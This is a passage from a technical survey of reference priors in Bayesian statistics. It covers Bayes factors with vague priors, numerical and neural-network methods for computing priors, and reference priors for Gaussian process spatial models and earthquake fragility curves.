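A vague proper prior replaces the arbitrary constant with an arbitrary width. With a normal prior centred on 0, the same reading of 2 gives these results:

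| Standard deviation of the prior | Posterior mean of $\theta$ when it is free | Bayes factor for $\theta=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.98 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 135 |

In the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, the estimate hardly moves as the prior widens, but the evidence for $\theta=0$ grows without limit. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié analyse it as another case where convergence fails on average. If the hypothesis $\theta=0$ has prior probability $\rho$, the posterior for any fixed reading converges to certainty that $\theta=0$ as the width grows, but its average distance from that certainty, over the readings the prior predicts, stays at $1-\rho$. Improper priors are typically fine for estimation and prediction but not for testing, so Yang and Berger mark the proper priors in their catalogue in bold type. The arbitrary constant in an improper prior does cancel if both hypotheses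 contain the same nuisance parameter with the same improper prior, such as $1/\sigma$ for a common standard deviation.

A proper reference prior doesn't guarantee a usable Bayes factor. Wen and Li compute the Bayes factor as the posterior density at the point where all groups have equal response rates, divided by the prior density there. Their reference prior is proper and gives each group's rescaled response rate an independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. The difference between two such rates has infinite prior density at zero, because both densities rise without limit near 0 and 1. The denominator is therefore infinite, which makes the Bayes factor zero for practically any data. A flat prior on the rates does not have this problem.

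### Forcing the prior to be proper

Van Biesbroeck proposed building propriety into the criterion itself. Baillie, Van Biesbroeck and Gauchy (2025), in *Variational inference for approximate reference priors using neural networks*, summarise the method. They give two reasons for wanting a proper prior: nobody can draw samples from an improper one, and an improper one doesn't guarantee a proper posterior. The analyst chooses a positive function $w(\theta)$ and maximises the generalised mutual information, with an $\alpha$-divergence, among priors for which $\int w(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$ is finite. If $J$ is the Jeffreys prior and both $\int J\,w^{1/\alpha}\,d\theta$ and $\int J\,w^{1+1/\alpha}\,d\theta$ are finite, the solution for large samples is

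$$\pi(\theta)\;\propto\;J(\theta)\,w(\theta)^{1/\alpha},$$

which is proper. The Jeffreys prior keeps its shape wherever $w$ is nearly level, and $w$ makes it fall off where it would otherwise have infinite mass.

For a failure rate, $J=1/\theta$ has infinite mass at both ends. Take $\alpha=1/2$ and $w(\theta)=1/(\theta^{\tau}+\theta^{-\tau})$ with a small positive $\tau$. The constrained prior is then

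$$\pi(\theta)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\theta\,(\theta^{\tau}+\theta^{-\tau})^2},$$

under which $\log\theta$ has a logistic distribution centred on zero with scale $1/(2\tau)$. With $\tau=0.1$, the middle 90% of the prior runs from about $4\times10^{-7}$ to $2.5\times10^{6}$ failures per hour, so for ordinary data the posterior is almost the same as under $1/\theta$.

The choice of $w$ reintroduces a scale, because the prior centres on a rate of one per hour, whereas an analyst who worked in years would centre it on one per year. Bayes factors now exist, but they are only as reliable as $w$. Halving $\tau$ halves the prior density at moderate rates and so nearly doubles any Bayes factor against the model. The analyst now has to defend an explicit choice of $w$ in place of an arbitrary constant, and for testing, that choice needs real knowledge about plausible values. For estimation, the constraint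 is an easy safeguard in models where propriety is hard to prove, including the Gaussian process models for spatial data.

### What can happen to a reference prior

A reference prior must be permissible, so some models may have none. In the two-part mixture, no sample size fixes this, and the options are a proper prior based on outside knowledge or a data-dependent prior like those Larry Wasserman has proposed. In a time series where each value is $\rho$ times the last plus noise, the reference prior for $\rho$ exists but depends on the length of the series. Yang and Berger list a substitute that does not depend on the length and recommend it for typical use. It is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ for $\rho$ between $-1$ and 1, and to $1/(|\rho|\sqrt{\rho^2-1})$ outside that range.

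| Case | Model and quantity of interest | Prior | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | Mean of normal readings, known spread | Constant | Proper from one reading, exact coverage |
| Exists | Mean of normal readings, unknown spread | $1/\sigma$ | Proper from two unequal readings, exact coverage |
| Exists | Upper limit $\theta$ of uniform data | $1/\theta$ | Proper from one observation, exact coverage |
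| Exists | Product of two positive normal means | $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ | Proper, coverage error of order $1/n$ |
| Depends on the design | Success rate, number of trials fixed | $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$ | Proper for any data |
| Depends on the design | Success rate, trials until the $r$-th success | $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$ | Improper prior, proper posterior |
| Depends on the sample size | Time series with coefficient $\rho$ | Changes with the length of the series | Proper posterior, fixed substitute available |
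| Does not exist | Location, one reading with extremely heavy-tailed error | Constant is not permissible | Exact coverage, infinite average divergence |
| Does not exist | Two-part normal mixture | Flat and Jeffreys priors both fail | Improper posterior for every sample size |

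## Computing a reference prior numerically

Many models have no known formula for their reference prior. For a model with one parameter, a computer can still estimate the prior at any chosen value of $\theta$ by simulating data from the model at that value, evaluating the log posterior density there, and averaging the results. The calculation uses a fixed number $k$ of repetitions of the experiment in place of the limit.

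### The simulation algorithm

Bernardo published the algorithm in 2005, and Berger and colleagues restated it with their formal definition. It has four steps:

1. Choose a moderate number of repetitions $k$, a positive starting prior $\pi^*(\theta)$, such as a constant, and the number $m$ of data sets to simulate.
2. Fix one value of $\theta$. For each $j$ from 1 to $m$, draw $k$ observations $x_{1j},\dots,x_{kj}$ from $p(x\mid\theta)$. Then compute $c_j=\int\prod_i p(x_{ij}\mid\tau)\,\pi^*(\tau)\,d\tau$ by numerical integration and $r_j=\log\big[\prod_i p(x_{ij}\mid\theta)\,\pi^*(\theta)/c_j\big]$.
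3. Average the $r_j$ and take the exponential. The result is the prior at this $\theta$, up to a constant factor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other value of $\theta$ required, and interpolate between the points.

The number $r_j$ is the log posterior density at the parameter value that generated the data. The integral $c_j$ runs over all parameter values $\tau$ so that the posterior integrates to one. Only the ratios between the computed prior values matter, so the analyst finally rescales them to make the prior equal 1 at a convenient parameter value.

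The product of $k$ densities is often too small for a computer to store. If 500 observations each have density $1/90$, the product is about $10^{-977}$, but the smallest ordinary floating-point numbers are near $10^{-308}$. The program should therefore add log densities and subtract the largest total before taking exponentials. The likelihood is also a narrow spike when $k$ is large, so the integration points must lie close to it.

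Sometimes the starting prior gives a posterior with a known formula, so step 2 needs no integration. In Bernardo's example, the exponential model, a starting prior $\theta^a$ gives a gamma posterior.

The systematic error depends on $k$, and the random error depends on $m$. In a regular model, $r_j$ is approximately a constant minus $z^2/2$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable, so the standard deviation of $r_j$ is about 0.71. The ratio of two independently computed prior values then has a relative random error of about $1/\sqrt m$, which is 4.5% for 500 data sets and 1% for 10,000.

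Reusing the same random numbers at every $\theta$ reduces this error with little extra computation. For example, an exponential lifetime with failure rate $\theta$ is a standard exponential variable divided by $\theta$. If the program uses the same standard variables for every rate, the random errors cancel in the ratio, leaving exactly $1/\theta$. In most other models the errors cancel only in part.

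### Two tests against known priors

Bernardo tested the algorithm on the exponential model, whose reference prior is $1/\theta$. He computed the prior at nine points, evenly spaced on the log scale from $e^{-3}$ to $e^3$, using 500 simulated samples of 25 observations for each point, or only 112,500 observations in total. On his graph, the points follow the exact curve closely. However, the prior falls from about 20 to 0.05 over the plotted range, so a 5% error would be hard to see, and the graph tests only whether the algorithm recovers the prior's general shape.

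Berger and colleagues chose a harder test, the uniform distribution between $\theta$ and $\theta^2$, which is not a regular model. They again computed the prior at nine points, this time with 1,000 samples of 500 observations each, and rescaled the values so that the prior equals 1 at $\theta=2$. They report that the values agreed with the exact prior to four decimals.

That accuracy is hard to reconcile with 1,000 samples. At $\theta=2$ the standard deviation of $r_j$ is about 0.9, so the random error is about 3% for each point and 4% for a ratio. Shared random numbers would reduce the error but still leave mistakes around the third decimal. The same points had also led to the wrong formula $1/(\theta-1)$, which differs from the exact prior by about 5% at both $\theta=1.5$ and $\theta=3$. Points correct to four decimals would have ruled it out. An accuracy of a few per cent is consistent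 with both the sample size and the mistaken guess.

### The triangular distribution

The algorithm is most useful where nobody has a formula. Berger and colleagues take the triangular distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, whose density rises in a straight line to a peak at $\theta$ and falls in a straight line after it:

$$p(x\mid\theta)=\begin{cases}2x/\theta, & 0<x\le\theta,\\ 2(1-x)/(1-\theta), & \theta<x<1.\end{cases}$$

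An observation falls below $\theta$ with probability $\theta$. The model has no useful sufficient statistic, so evaluating the likelihood always requires all the observations. The expected curvature formula gives $-1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, which is negative and so has no real square root. Berger and colleagues conclude that the Jeffreys prior does not exist.

The reference prior was computed at 13 evenly spaced values of $\theta$, with 2,500 samples of 2,000 observations at each. The Beta(1/2, 1/2) density fits the points almost perfectly. Each ratio has a random error of about 2%, so the fit alone can't rule out similar curves.

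They support the result with a heuristic argument. They estimate $\theta$ by the point $t$ at which the share of observations below $t$ equals $t$. In large samples this estimator is approximately normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/k}$. The shortcut of using the reciprocal of the standard deviation as the prior then gives a prior proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$. The shortcut is valid only if the estimator keeps all the information in a large sample, and they do not prove that it does.

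The slope of the log likelihood makes this plausible. If $r$ of the $k$ observations lie below $\theta$, the slope at $\theta$ is

$$-\frac r\theta+\frac{k-r}{1-\theta}=\frac{k\theta-r}{\theta(1-\theta)} ,$$

which depends on the data only through $r$, the same count that the estimator uses. The slope also explains the negative curvature. For one observation it averages zero, and its variance is $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$. In a smooth model this variance equals the Fisher information. Here the curvature formula misses the sharp downward kink in the log likelihood where $\theta=x$, and adding the kink gives the same $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$. Defined through the variance of the slope, then, a Jeffreys prior does exist for the triangular distribution, and it is Beta(1/2, 1/2).

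### What the computation costs

The 13 points for the triangular distribution required $13\times2{,}500\times2{,}000$, or 65 million, simulated observations and 32,500 integrals. If each integral uses 200 values of $\tau$, and the program evaluates the density of all 2,000 observations at each value, that makes 13 billion density evaluations. An ordinary computer can do this for one parameter, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The table assumes 13 prior values and 200 integration points for each parameter, with the same samples as before.

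| Parameters | Points at which to compute the prior | Simulated observations | Points in each integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 65 million | 200 |
| 2 | 169 | 845 million | 40,000 |
| 3 | 2,197 | 11 billion | 8 million |
| 5 | 371,293 | 1.9 trillion | 320 billion |

A more efficient integration method would reduce the values in the last column, but it would not solve the main problem, which is that the algorithm computes the wrong prior when there are several parameters. On a joint grid, it approximates the prior that maximises the information about all the parameters together. In regular models this is the multivariate Jeffreys prior, which the sequential procedure was designed to avoid.

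Berger and colleagues found no explicit formula for the sequential procedure. With one parameter, the unknown constant factor in the prior cancels when we divide by $f_k(\theta_0)$. With a nuisance parameter $\lambda$, the conditional prior $\pi(\lambda\mid\theta)$ has a separate constant factor at each $\theta$, and these factors affect the prior for $\theta$. If the conditional prior has infinite mass, the factors can be defined only on bounded ranges of $\lambda$, so any general formula seems to need a limit over widening ranges. The choice of ranges can change the result, as it did for the product of two positive means.

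For a regular model, the analyst can avoid simulating posteriors by estimating the Fisher matrix numerically at each grid point and putting it into the formulas of the sequential procedure, which then need only ordinary integrals. The analyst must still choose the ranges. In September 2026, Wen and Li derived their prior for patients treated on both eyes or both ears by hand, and got the same result whichever group of parameters they ranked first.

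### An iterative Markov chain method

An older approach keeps $k$ fixed and searches for the prior that maximises the expected information from $k$ observations. Lafferty and Wasserman (2013), in *Iterative Markov Chain Monte Carlo Computation of Reference Priors and Minimax Risk*, describe a method that they first presented at a conference in 2001. It builds on an algorithm for the capacity of a communication channel, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto found independently in 1972. The algorithm starts from any prior $p_0$ and repeats the update

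$$p_{t+1}(\theta)\;\propto\;p_t(\theta)\,e^{g_t(\theta)},$$

where $g_t(\theta)$ is the average information gain at $\theta$ under the current prior. Each update moves mass towards the values that the data can reveal easily, and the updates stop changing the prior when the gain is equal wherever the prior has mass.

For one toss of a coin, starting from the flat prior, the gain is 0.693 at $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$ and zero at $\theta=0.5$. Each update therefore doubles the density at the ends relative to the middle, and after ten updates the ratio is 1,024. The sequence converges to the prior with half its mass on 0 and half on 1.

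For a continuous parameter, the gain involves an integral over the current prior. Lafferty and Wasserman approximate this integral by averaging over samples drawn from that prior with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a Markov chain method that needs only ratios of densities. Their simulations used 10,000 steps in each round. The sampling errors add up over the rounds, and their analysis suggests that the number of samples should grow with the square of the round number, so the total work grows roughly with the cube of the number of rounds. In a simplified version of the algorithm, they also reuse the same random numbers in every round, which controls the errors better.

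The method produces samples from the prior, so the analyst does not have to choose points in advance. But it uses a finite $k$ instead of taking the limit, so its target is a prior made of isolated points, as in the coin example. A larger $k$ brings this prior closer to the reference prior, but the algorithm must sum over every possible data set, which Lafferty and Wasserman name as the main limitation. For coin tosses, counting heads reduces the $2^k$ sequences to $k+1$ cases, but the triangular distribution allows no such reduction. Lafferty and Wasserman also had to restrict the parameter to a bounded interval for the Poisson and normal models, and the prior then accumulated mass on the boundary.

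The prior for finite $k$ is the right target for a different problem, in which a forecaster predicts $k$ observations one after another and loses minus the log of the probability given to each outcome. A rival who knows $\theta$ loses less on average. David Haussler proved in 1997 that the smallest worst-case gap between their expected losses equals the largest expected information over all priors. For one coin toss this gap is $\log 2$, and the forecaster achieves it by giving heads probability one half.

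### A lower bound on the information

Later methods choose a family of priors in advance and use optimisation to find its best member, an approach known as variational inference. The obstacle is the predictive probability $p(x)$ inside the expected information, because it is an integral over the prior. Nalisnick and Smyth (2017), in *Learning Approximately Objective Priors*, replaced it with something larger and easier to compute, the highest likelihood that any parameter value gives to the data. The replacement can only lower the expected information, so it gives a lower bound:

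$$I\{p\mid M\}\;\ge\;\int p(\theta)\int p(x\mid\theta)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{\max_\tau p(x\mid\tau)}\,dx\,d\theta .$$

In practice, the maximum is taken over a limited number of draws from the current prior. The optimisation then favours priors whose draws predict different data. For a normal mean, the criterion is half the squared distance between two draws, so the optimisation widens the prior without limit, which agrees with the flat reference prior.

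The limited number of draws is essential, although it means the criterion is no longer a guaranteed bound. With the true maximum, the inner integral in the formula does not depend on the prior, so the bound is an average of a fixed function of $\theta$. A prior with all its mass on one point can then maximise it. For one coin toss, the bound is zero both for the prior with half its mass on each of $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$, whose expected information is 0.693, and for the prior with all its mass on $\theta=0$, whose expected information is zero.

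Nalisnick and Smyth compared three versions of their approach with the 2009 algorithm and the Markov chain method on three parameters with known reference priors: a success rate, the standard deviation of a normal distribution and a Poisson rate. Their versions ran much faster and came closer to the known prior in almost every comparison. The exceptions all involved success rates or Poisson rates. Two of the three known priors are improper, so the comparison truncated them to a finite grid, and the measured distances from these two priors depend on where they were truncated.

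They also tried normal distributions with more and more unknown standard deviations. With more parameters, a limited number of draws is less likely to include one that fits the simulated data well. The criterion then loses the term that spreads the prior out, and the prior tends to concentrate.

### Pushing samples through a neural network

Baillie and colleagues extended this work in 2025 to several parameters and to the generalised information with $\alpha$-divergences. They represent the prior by a procedure for sampling from it. The procedure draws a vector $\varepsilon$ of 50 independent standard normal numbers, and a neural network with adjustable weights $w$ turns it into a parameter value $\theta=h_w(\varepsilon)$. Changing the weights changes the distribution of $\theta$.

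For example, take a coin whose probability of heads is $\theta=1/(1+e^{-w\varepsilon})$, where $\varepsilon$ is a single standard normal number, so the log odds of heads are normal with standard deviation $w$. Most values of $\theta$ lie near one half when $w=1$, but they gather near 0 and 1 when $w=3$, much like Beta(1/2, 1/2), whose log odds have standard deviation $\pi$. The match is poor at the extremes, because the log odds under Beta(1/2, 1/2) have heavier tails than any normal distribution.

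The optimisation needs to know how the expected information changes with the weights. For the ordinary expected information, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial w}=\mathrm E_\varepsilon\!\left[g'(\theta)\,\frac{\partial h_w(\varepsilon)}{\partial w}\right],\qquad g'(\theta)=\mathrm E_{x\mid\theta}\!\left[\frac{\partial\log p(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta}\,\log\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x)}\right].$$

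The factor $g'(\theta)$ gives the direction to move a sampled $\theta$ to increase its information gain, and the other factor gives the change in the weights that moves it that way. Changing the prior also changes $p(x)$. This effect cancels for the ordinary information but adds a second term for an $\alpha$-divergence.

The program estimates $g'(\theta)$ from simulated data and computes the derivative of the network by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to the program's operations. By default, Baillie and colleagues use 10 repetitions of the experiment, 1,000 simulated data sets, and 50 prior draws to estimate $p(x)$. More repetitions would bring the target closer to the reference prior, but they lengthen the computation and narrow the likelihood, so fewer of the 50 draws contribute to $p(x)$.

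Such a prior generally has no usable density, because many different vectors $\varepsilon$ can give the same $\theta$. This is a problem for posterior sampling, which normally multiplies the prior density by the likelihood. Baillie and colleagues avoid it by sampling $\varepsilon$ instead:

1. Use the normal density of $\varepsilon$ as the prior and $p(x\mid h_w(\varepsilon))$ as the likelihood.
2. Run the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm on $\varepsilon$ with the product of the two.
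3. Put every sampled $\varepsilon$ through the network to get a sample of $\theta$.

The samples have exactly the posterior distribution that the network's prior implies, once the chain has converged.

### The multinomial and probit experiments

The first main experiment uses a table with four categories, where the correct answer is known to be the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an observation to each category. A one-layer network learned a prior with roughly the right shape but too much weight where a category's share is close to 0 or 1.

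The cause may be the lower bound that Baillie and colleagues used as the objective here. With a near-exact maximum likelihood, the bound is highest at the corners of the range, where one category takes every observation. The finite number of repetitions has a similar effect, as it does in the method of Lafferty and Wasserman.

Baillie and colleagues measured the error in the learned prior with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions, estimated from samples, that is zero only when the distributions are identical. For five values of $\alpha$, the learned prior's distance from the Jeffreys prior was between 0.053 and 0.078. Two independent sets of samples from the Jeffreys prior gave a distance of about 0.001. The learned prior was therefore clearly wrong, and the choice of $\alpha$ made little difference. Baillie and colleagues advise against values close to 1, which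 make the computation unstable.

The posteriors were much closer, with distances between 0.0005 and 0.0034. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any smooth prior would have given similar posteriors. The data consisted of 100 observations, and the Jeffreys prior has the weight of two. With 20 observations in one category, the posterior mean is 0.2010 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.2019 under a flat prior, a small difference relative to the posterior standard deviation of 0.04.

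The second experiment has no exact answer. In the probit model, the probability that a structure fails in an earthquake depends on the intensity $a$ of the ground motion:

$$P(\text{failure}\mid a)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log a-\log\theta_1}{\theta_2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Half the structures fail at intensity $\theta_1$, and $\theta_2$ determines how gradually the probability rises. Baillie and colleagues took as their benchmark a Jeffreys prior computed by numerical integration on a grid.

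With 50 observations, the learned posterior matched the benchmark well for $\theta_1$, but its upper tail for $\theta_2$ was too light. This happened because the Jeffreys prior falls like $1/\theta_2^3$ for large $\theta_2$, while a one-layer network produces a tail that falls like a normal density. The data can't correct this because, as $\theta_2$ grows, every failure probability approaches one half and the likelihood levels off at $2^{-50}$, so the posterior's tail has the same shape as the prior's.

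They repeated the training with 100 random seeds. The resulting posteriors were close to the benchmark for $\theta_1$ and somewhat more variable for $\theta_2$. When they added a constraint to make the prior proper, the variation increased, and for $\theta_2$ above 0.5 the benchmark lay outside the range of the 100 results.

With small data sets, the exact Jeffreys prior can give an improper posterior. If every structure that failed met a stronger ground motion than every structure that survived, which is common with 5 or 10 observations, the likelihood does not fall to zero as $\theta_2$ does. The Jeffreys prior behaves like $1/\theta_2$ near $\theta_2 = 0$ and has infinite mass there, so the posterior is improper. A network with finite weights always gives a proper prior, and hence a proper posterior, so the calculation can return an ordinary-looking result even in these cases. Baillie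 and colleagues noticed that their Markov chains converged less clearly for such data.

Like the joint grid, the method aims at the multivariate Jeffreys prior in regular models, whatever the quantity of interest.

### Sampling the Jeffreys prior and working without a likelihood

If the analyst wants the multivariate Jeffreys prior, a Markov chain can draw from it directly. *A Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm for Sampling Jeffreys Prior* (Shi, Lakshminarayanan and Rojas, 2025) describes a chain whose proposed moves follow the gradient of $\tfrac12\log\det I(\theta)$, where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher matrix, with random noise added. The chain accepts or rejects each move so that its long-run distribution is the Jeffreys prior. An improper prior has no distribution to sample from, so the analyst must first restrict it to a region where its mass is finite.

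They test the method on a bent coin that lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(\varphi/\pi)^3$, where $\varphi$ is the angle of the bend. The exact Jeffreys prior is proportional to

$$\frac{\varphi^2}{\sqrt{1-(\varphi/\pi)^6}} ,$$

which is zero for an unbent coin, because a slight bend hardly changes the tosses. This makes it a good test, as a flat prior on the angle would look quite different.

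For systems observed through noise, the Fisher matrix often has no formula, so Shi and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They argue that the accept-or-reject step corrects the resulting errors, which is true for errors in the slope because they affect only the proposed moves. But the acceptance probability also uses the estimated matrix, and errors there can change the distribution to which the chain converges.

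Some scientific models are computer simulations that can produce data but can't give the probability of a data set. All the methods above need that probability or its derivatives. *Learning Likelihood-Free Reference Priors* (2025) instead estimates the expected information from simulated pairs of parameters and data, and then maximises the estimate. One kind of estimator uses the distances between neighbouring samples, and another trains a neural network. The analyst has no likelihood to check the estimate against, and an error in the estimate leads directly to a wrong prior.

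These papers of 2025 appear to be the latest work on general numerical methods.

### A checklist for a numerical prior

1. **Run the program on a model with a known answer.** The exponential model should give $1/\theta$ and the coin Beta(1/2, 1/2). The test model should share the difficulty of the real one, such as an improper prior, a range that depends on the parameter, or several parameters.
2. **Increase the number of repetitions.** For the coin with a flat starting prior, the density at 0.1 divided by the density at 0.5 is 1.82 with 10 repetitions and 1.68 with 100, and the limit is 1.67. The analyst should raise $k$ until the changes are smaller than the random error.
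3. **Change the starting prior.** Different answers show that $k$ is too small. Similar answers do not show that it is large enough: with 10 tosses, the flat and Beta(1/2, 1/2) starting priors nearly agree, but both results are about 8% too high. For a network, the analyst should change the initial weights and also the type of network, since two networks with the same kind of tail can agree on a wrong one.
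4. **Measure the random error.** Repeating the calculation with fresh random numbers shows how much the points move. A change of 1% means nothing if the calculation used 500 data sets.
5. **Test the posterior on little data.** With 100 observations a bad prior can give a good posterior. Five or ten observations, and the tails of the posterior, are more revealing.
6. **Prove separately that the posterior is proper.** A grid that stops at a finite value and a network with finite weights both give proper priors, so neither can show that the exact prior fails.

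## Reference priors for spatial models, earthquake damage and particle counts

Analysts have derived reference priors for spatial data, earthquake damage and particle collision counts. In all these models, the likelihood levels off at a positive value in part of the parameter space instead of falling to zero. The posterior is then proper only if the prior has finite mass in that region, which the flat and vague priors common in these fields often lack.

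### Spatial data and computer models

Someone who has measured lead pollution at 100 sites and wants to estimate it elsewhere needs a model of how similar nearby places are. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, in which the measurements are jointly normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between two sites depends on the distance $d$ between them. In the exponential version the correlation is $e^{-d/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the correlation length. Engineers apply the same model to slow computer simulations, with the input settings of a run in place of the site. The fitted process, called an emulator, predicts the output of runs that nobody has carried out.

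When $\theta$ is far below the smallest distance between sites, the measurements are practically independent, and lowering $\theta$ further has almost no effect. When $\theta$ is far above the largest distance, the difference between two measurements a distance $d$ apart has a variance of about $2\sigma^2 d/\theta$. The data then determine only the ratio $\sigma^2/\theta$, so every large $\theta$ has a matching $\sigma^2$ that fits about equally well. Averaged over $\mu$ with a constant prior and over $\sigma^2$ with the prior $1/\sigma^2$, the likelihood tends to a positive constant both as $\theta$ goes to zero and as it goes to infinity.

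Suppose three sites lie 1 km apart on a line and the readings are 0, 1 and 3. Relative to its value at $\theta=0$, the averaged likelihood is 1.30 at 1.4 km, 1.56 at 10 km and 1.62 in the limit of infinite $\theta$. Because this limit is not zero, a flat prior on $\theta$ gives an improper posterior, and the same is true for any number of sites. If the analyst cuts the flat prior off at 1,000 km, the posterior median is about 500 km, so the cutoff determines the answer.

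In *Objective Bayesian Analysis of Spatially Correlated Data*, Berger, De Oliveira and Sansó (2001) compared the reference prior with the constant prior and other defaults. One of these defaults, the independence Jeffreys prior, is derived for $\sigma^2$ and $\theta$ as if the mean were known. Ordonez, Prates and colleagues warn in the manual for *OBASpatial*, a software package for spatial models, that this prior gives an improper posterior when the mean includes an unknown constant.

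The reference prior comes from removing the mean first. A contrast is a weighted sum of the measurements whose weights add up to zero, so that $\mu$ cancels. With $n$ sites there are $n-1$ independent contrasts. Let $C(\theta)$ be their covariance matrix divided by $\sigma^2$, and let $u_1,\dots,u_{n-1}$ be the eigenvalues of $C'(\theta)\,C(\theta)^{-1}$, which are the relative rates at which the variances of the contrasts change with $\theta$. The joint prior is $\pi(\theta)/\sigma^2$, with

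$$\pi(\theta)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2-\frac{1}{n-1}\Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)^2} .$$

The root is proportional to the standard deviation of the $u_i$. If all the variances changed at the same rate, a change in $\theta$ would look exactly like a change in $\sigma^2$, and the data would contain no information about $\theta$.

For three equally spaced sites we can work this out by hand. Let $\rho=e^{-d/\theta}$ be the correlation between neighbours. The two contrasts are the difference between the outer readings and the difference between the middle reading and the average of the outer ones. Their variances are proportional to $1-\rho^2$ and $(1-\rho)(3-\rho)$. The prior is the slope of the log ratio of these variances, and the prior probability that the correlation length is below $\theta$ is

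$$\frac{1}{\log 3}\,\log\frac{3(1+\rho)}{3-\rho} .$$

This prior is proper. For large $\theta$, both variances shrink in proportion to $1/\theta$, so their rates of change nearly cancel and the density falls like $1/\theta^2$. The independence Jeffreys prior also includes the average of the readings, whose variance does not shrink. Its rate of change therefore does not cancel with the other two, so the density falls only like $1/\theta$ and has infinite mass.

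The median of the reference prior for the correlation length is 1.3 times the spacing between the sites. It is 1.3 km for sites 1 km apart and 130 km for sites 100 km apart, even if both surveys measure the same pollutant in the same region. The prior depends on the spacing because the data can be used to estimate a correlation length only if it is comparable to the distances between sites. Subjective Bayesians would object to this dependence, as they do to a prior that depends on the stopping rule. In the example, the readings 0, 1 and 3 move the median only from 1.3 to about 1.55 km, so the posterior still depends mostly on the prior.

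### A gap in the proof for smooth surfaces

Berger, De Oliveira and Sansó argued that the reference posterior is always proper, and many later papers relied on their proof. Muré (2018), in *Propriety of the reference posterior distribution in Gaussian Process regression*, found that the proof covers only rough surfaces. When the correlation length $\theta$ is large, the correlation matrix of the measurements is a matrix of ones plus a small multiple of a matrix $D$, whose entries are the distances between sites raised to a power $q$. The proof requires $D$ to be invertible, which it is when $q$ is below 2, as in the exponential model, where $q=1$. When the correlation function is smooth, $q=2$ and the rank of $D$ is at most the dimension of the space plus two, so in the plane $D$ is not invertible if there are more than four sites.

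Muré proved that the posterior is proper for smooth surfaces too. In these models the variances of the contrasts can shrink like different powers of $\theta$, so their rates of change no longer cancel, and the prior may fall only like $1/\theta$. But the averaged likelihood then goes to zero for large $\theta$, which is enough to make the posterior proper. The only exceptions are data sets that the model produces with probability zero, such as identical readings at every site.

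The prior itself can therefore be improper, which undermines a proposal in the 2001 paper to use Bayes factors to choose how smooth the surface is. De Oliveira and Han (2022), in *Approximate Reference Priors for Gaussian Random Fields*, point out that the comparison is invalid whenever one of the candidate models has an improper prior for $\theta$.

Emulators usually need a separate correlation length for each input. Paulo derived reference priors for such models in 2005, and Gu, Wang and Berger showed in 2018 that the posterior is proper for more general sets of runs. According to De Oliveira and Han, nearly all such proofs have the gap Muré found. *A Comprehensive Bayesian Treatment of the Universal Kriging model* (2018) constructs a proper objective posterior for several correlation lengths in the Matérn model, a popular family that lets the analyst set the smoothness.

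The prior can also affect prediction. Maximum likelihood sometimes estimates a correlation length close to zero, and the emulator then predicts the overall mean almost everywhere between the runs. Maximum likelihood can also estimate an unrealistically large length. De Oliveira and Han report that in these cases Gu and colleagues found better-behaved estimates and smaller squared prediction errors under the reference prior.

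### The cost of many sites

Each evaluation of the exact prior requires inverting a matrix with one row per site, and the work grows with the cube of the number of sites. For most degrees of smoothness, the correlations also involve Bessel functions, which are slow to compute. The matrix is also nearly singular when $\theta$ is large. De Oliveira and Han timed 500 evaluations of the prior for the exponential model with a constant mean on a regular grid.

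| Number of sites | Exact prior | Approximate prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 400 | 42 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 1,600 | 44 minutes | 2.1 seconds |
| 10,000 | Not feasible | 10 seconds |

Computing the exact prior took 64 times as long for 1,600 sites as for 400, so the time grew as the cube of the number of sites. At that rate, 10,000 sites would take more than a week.

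Their approximation replaces the real sites with a regular grid, on which a sum of sine and cosine waves with nearly independent random coefficients approximates the process. The variances of the coefficients come from the spectral density, which describes how much of the variation occurs at each spatial frequency. The covariance matrix is then diagonal, which avoids inverting a large matrix. For a constant mean, the prior is proportional to the standard deviation, across frequencies, of the derivative of the log spectral density with respect to $\theta$. This has the same form as the exact prior, with frequencies in place of contrasts.

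The analyst has to choose the size and spacing of the artificial grid. When the survey is a small regular grid, De Oliveira and Han suggest making both 10% to 40% larger than the survey's. The approximate prior does not converge to the exact one in any strict sense, and it falls off faster for large $\theta$. In the Matérn model the approximate prior is always proper, so Bayes factors for the smoothness exist, but they depend to some extent on the artificial grid.

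De Oliveira and Han compared the two priors on measurements of lead in moss at 132 sites in Galicia, Spain. The most probable correlation length was 20 km under both. The 95% interval was 11.9 to 43.3 km with the exact prior and 12.5 to 42.6 km with the approximation. Drawing 10,000 posterior samples took 122 seconds with the exact prior and 78 seconds with the approximation. The time saving was modest because computing the likelihood also requires the inverse matrix. For very large surveys, the likelihood must be approximated too.

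### Earthquake damage

Nuclear plant operators need to know how likely each component is to fail in an earthquake. A fragility curve gives this probability as a function of the intensity of the ground motion. Tests are expensive and often show only whether the component failed, so the data may consist of a few dozen yes-or-no results. Engineers usually fit the probit model from the previous section, in which half the components fail at intensity $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ determines how gradually the failure probability rises.

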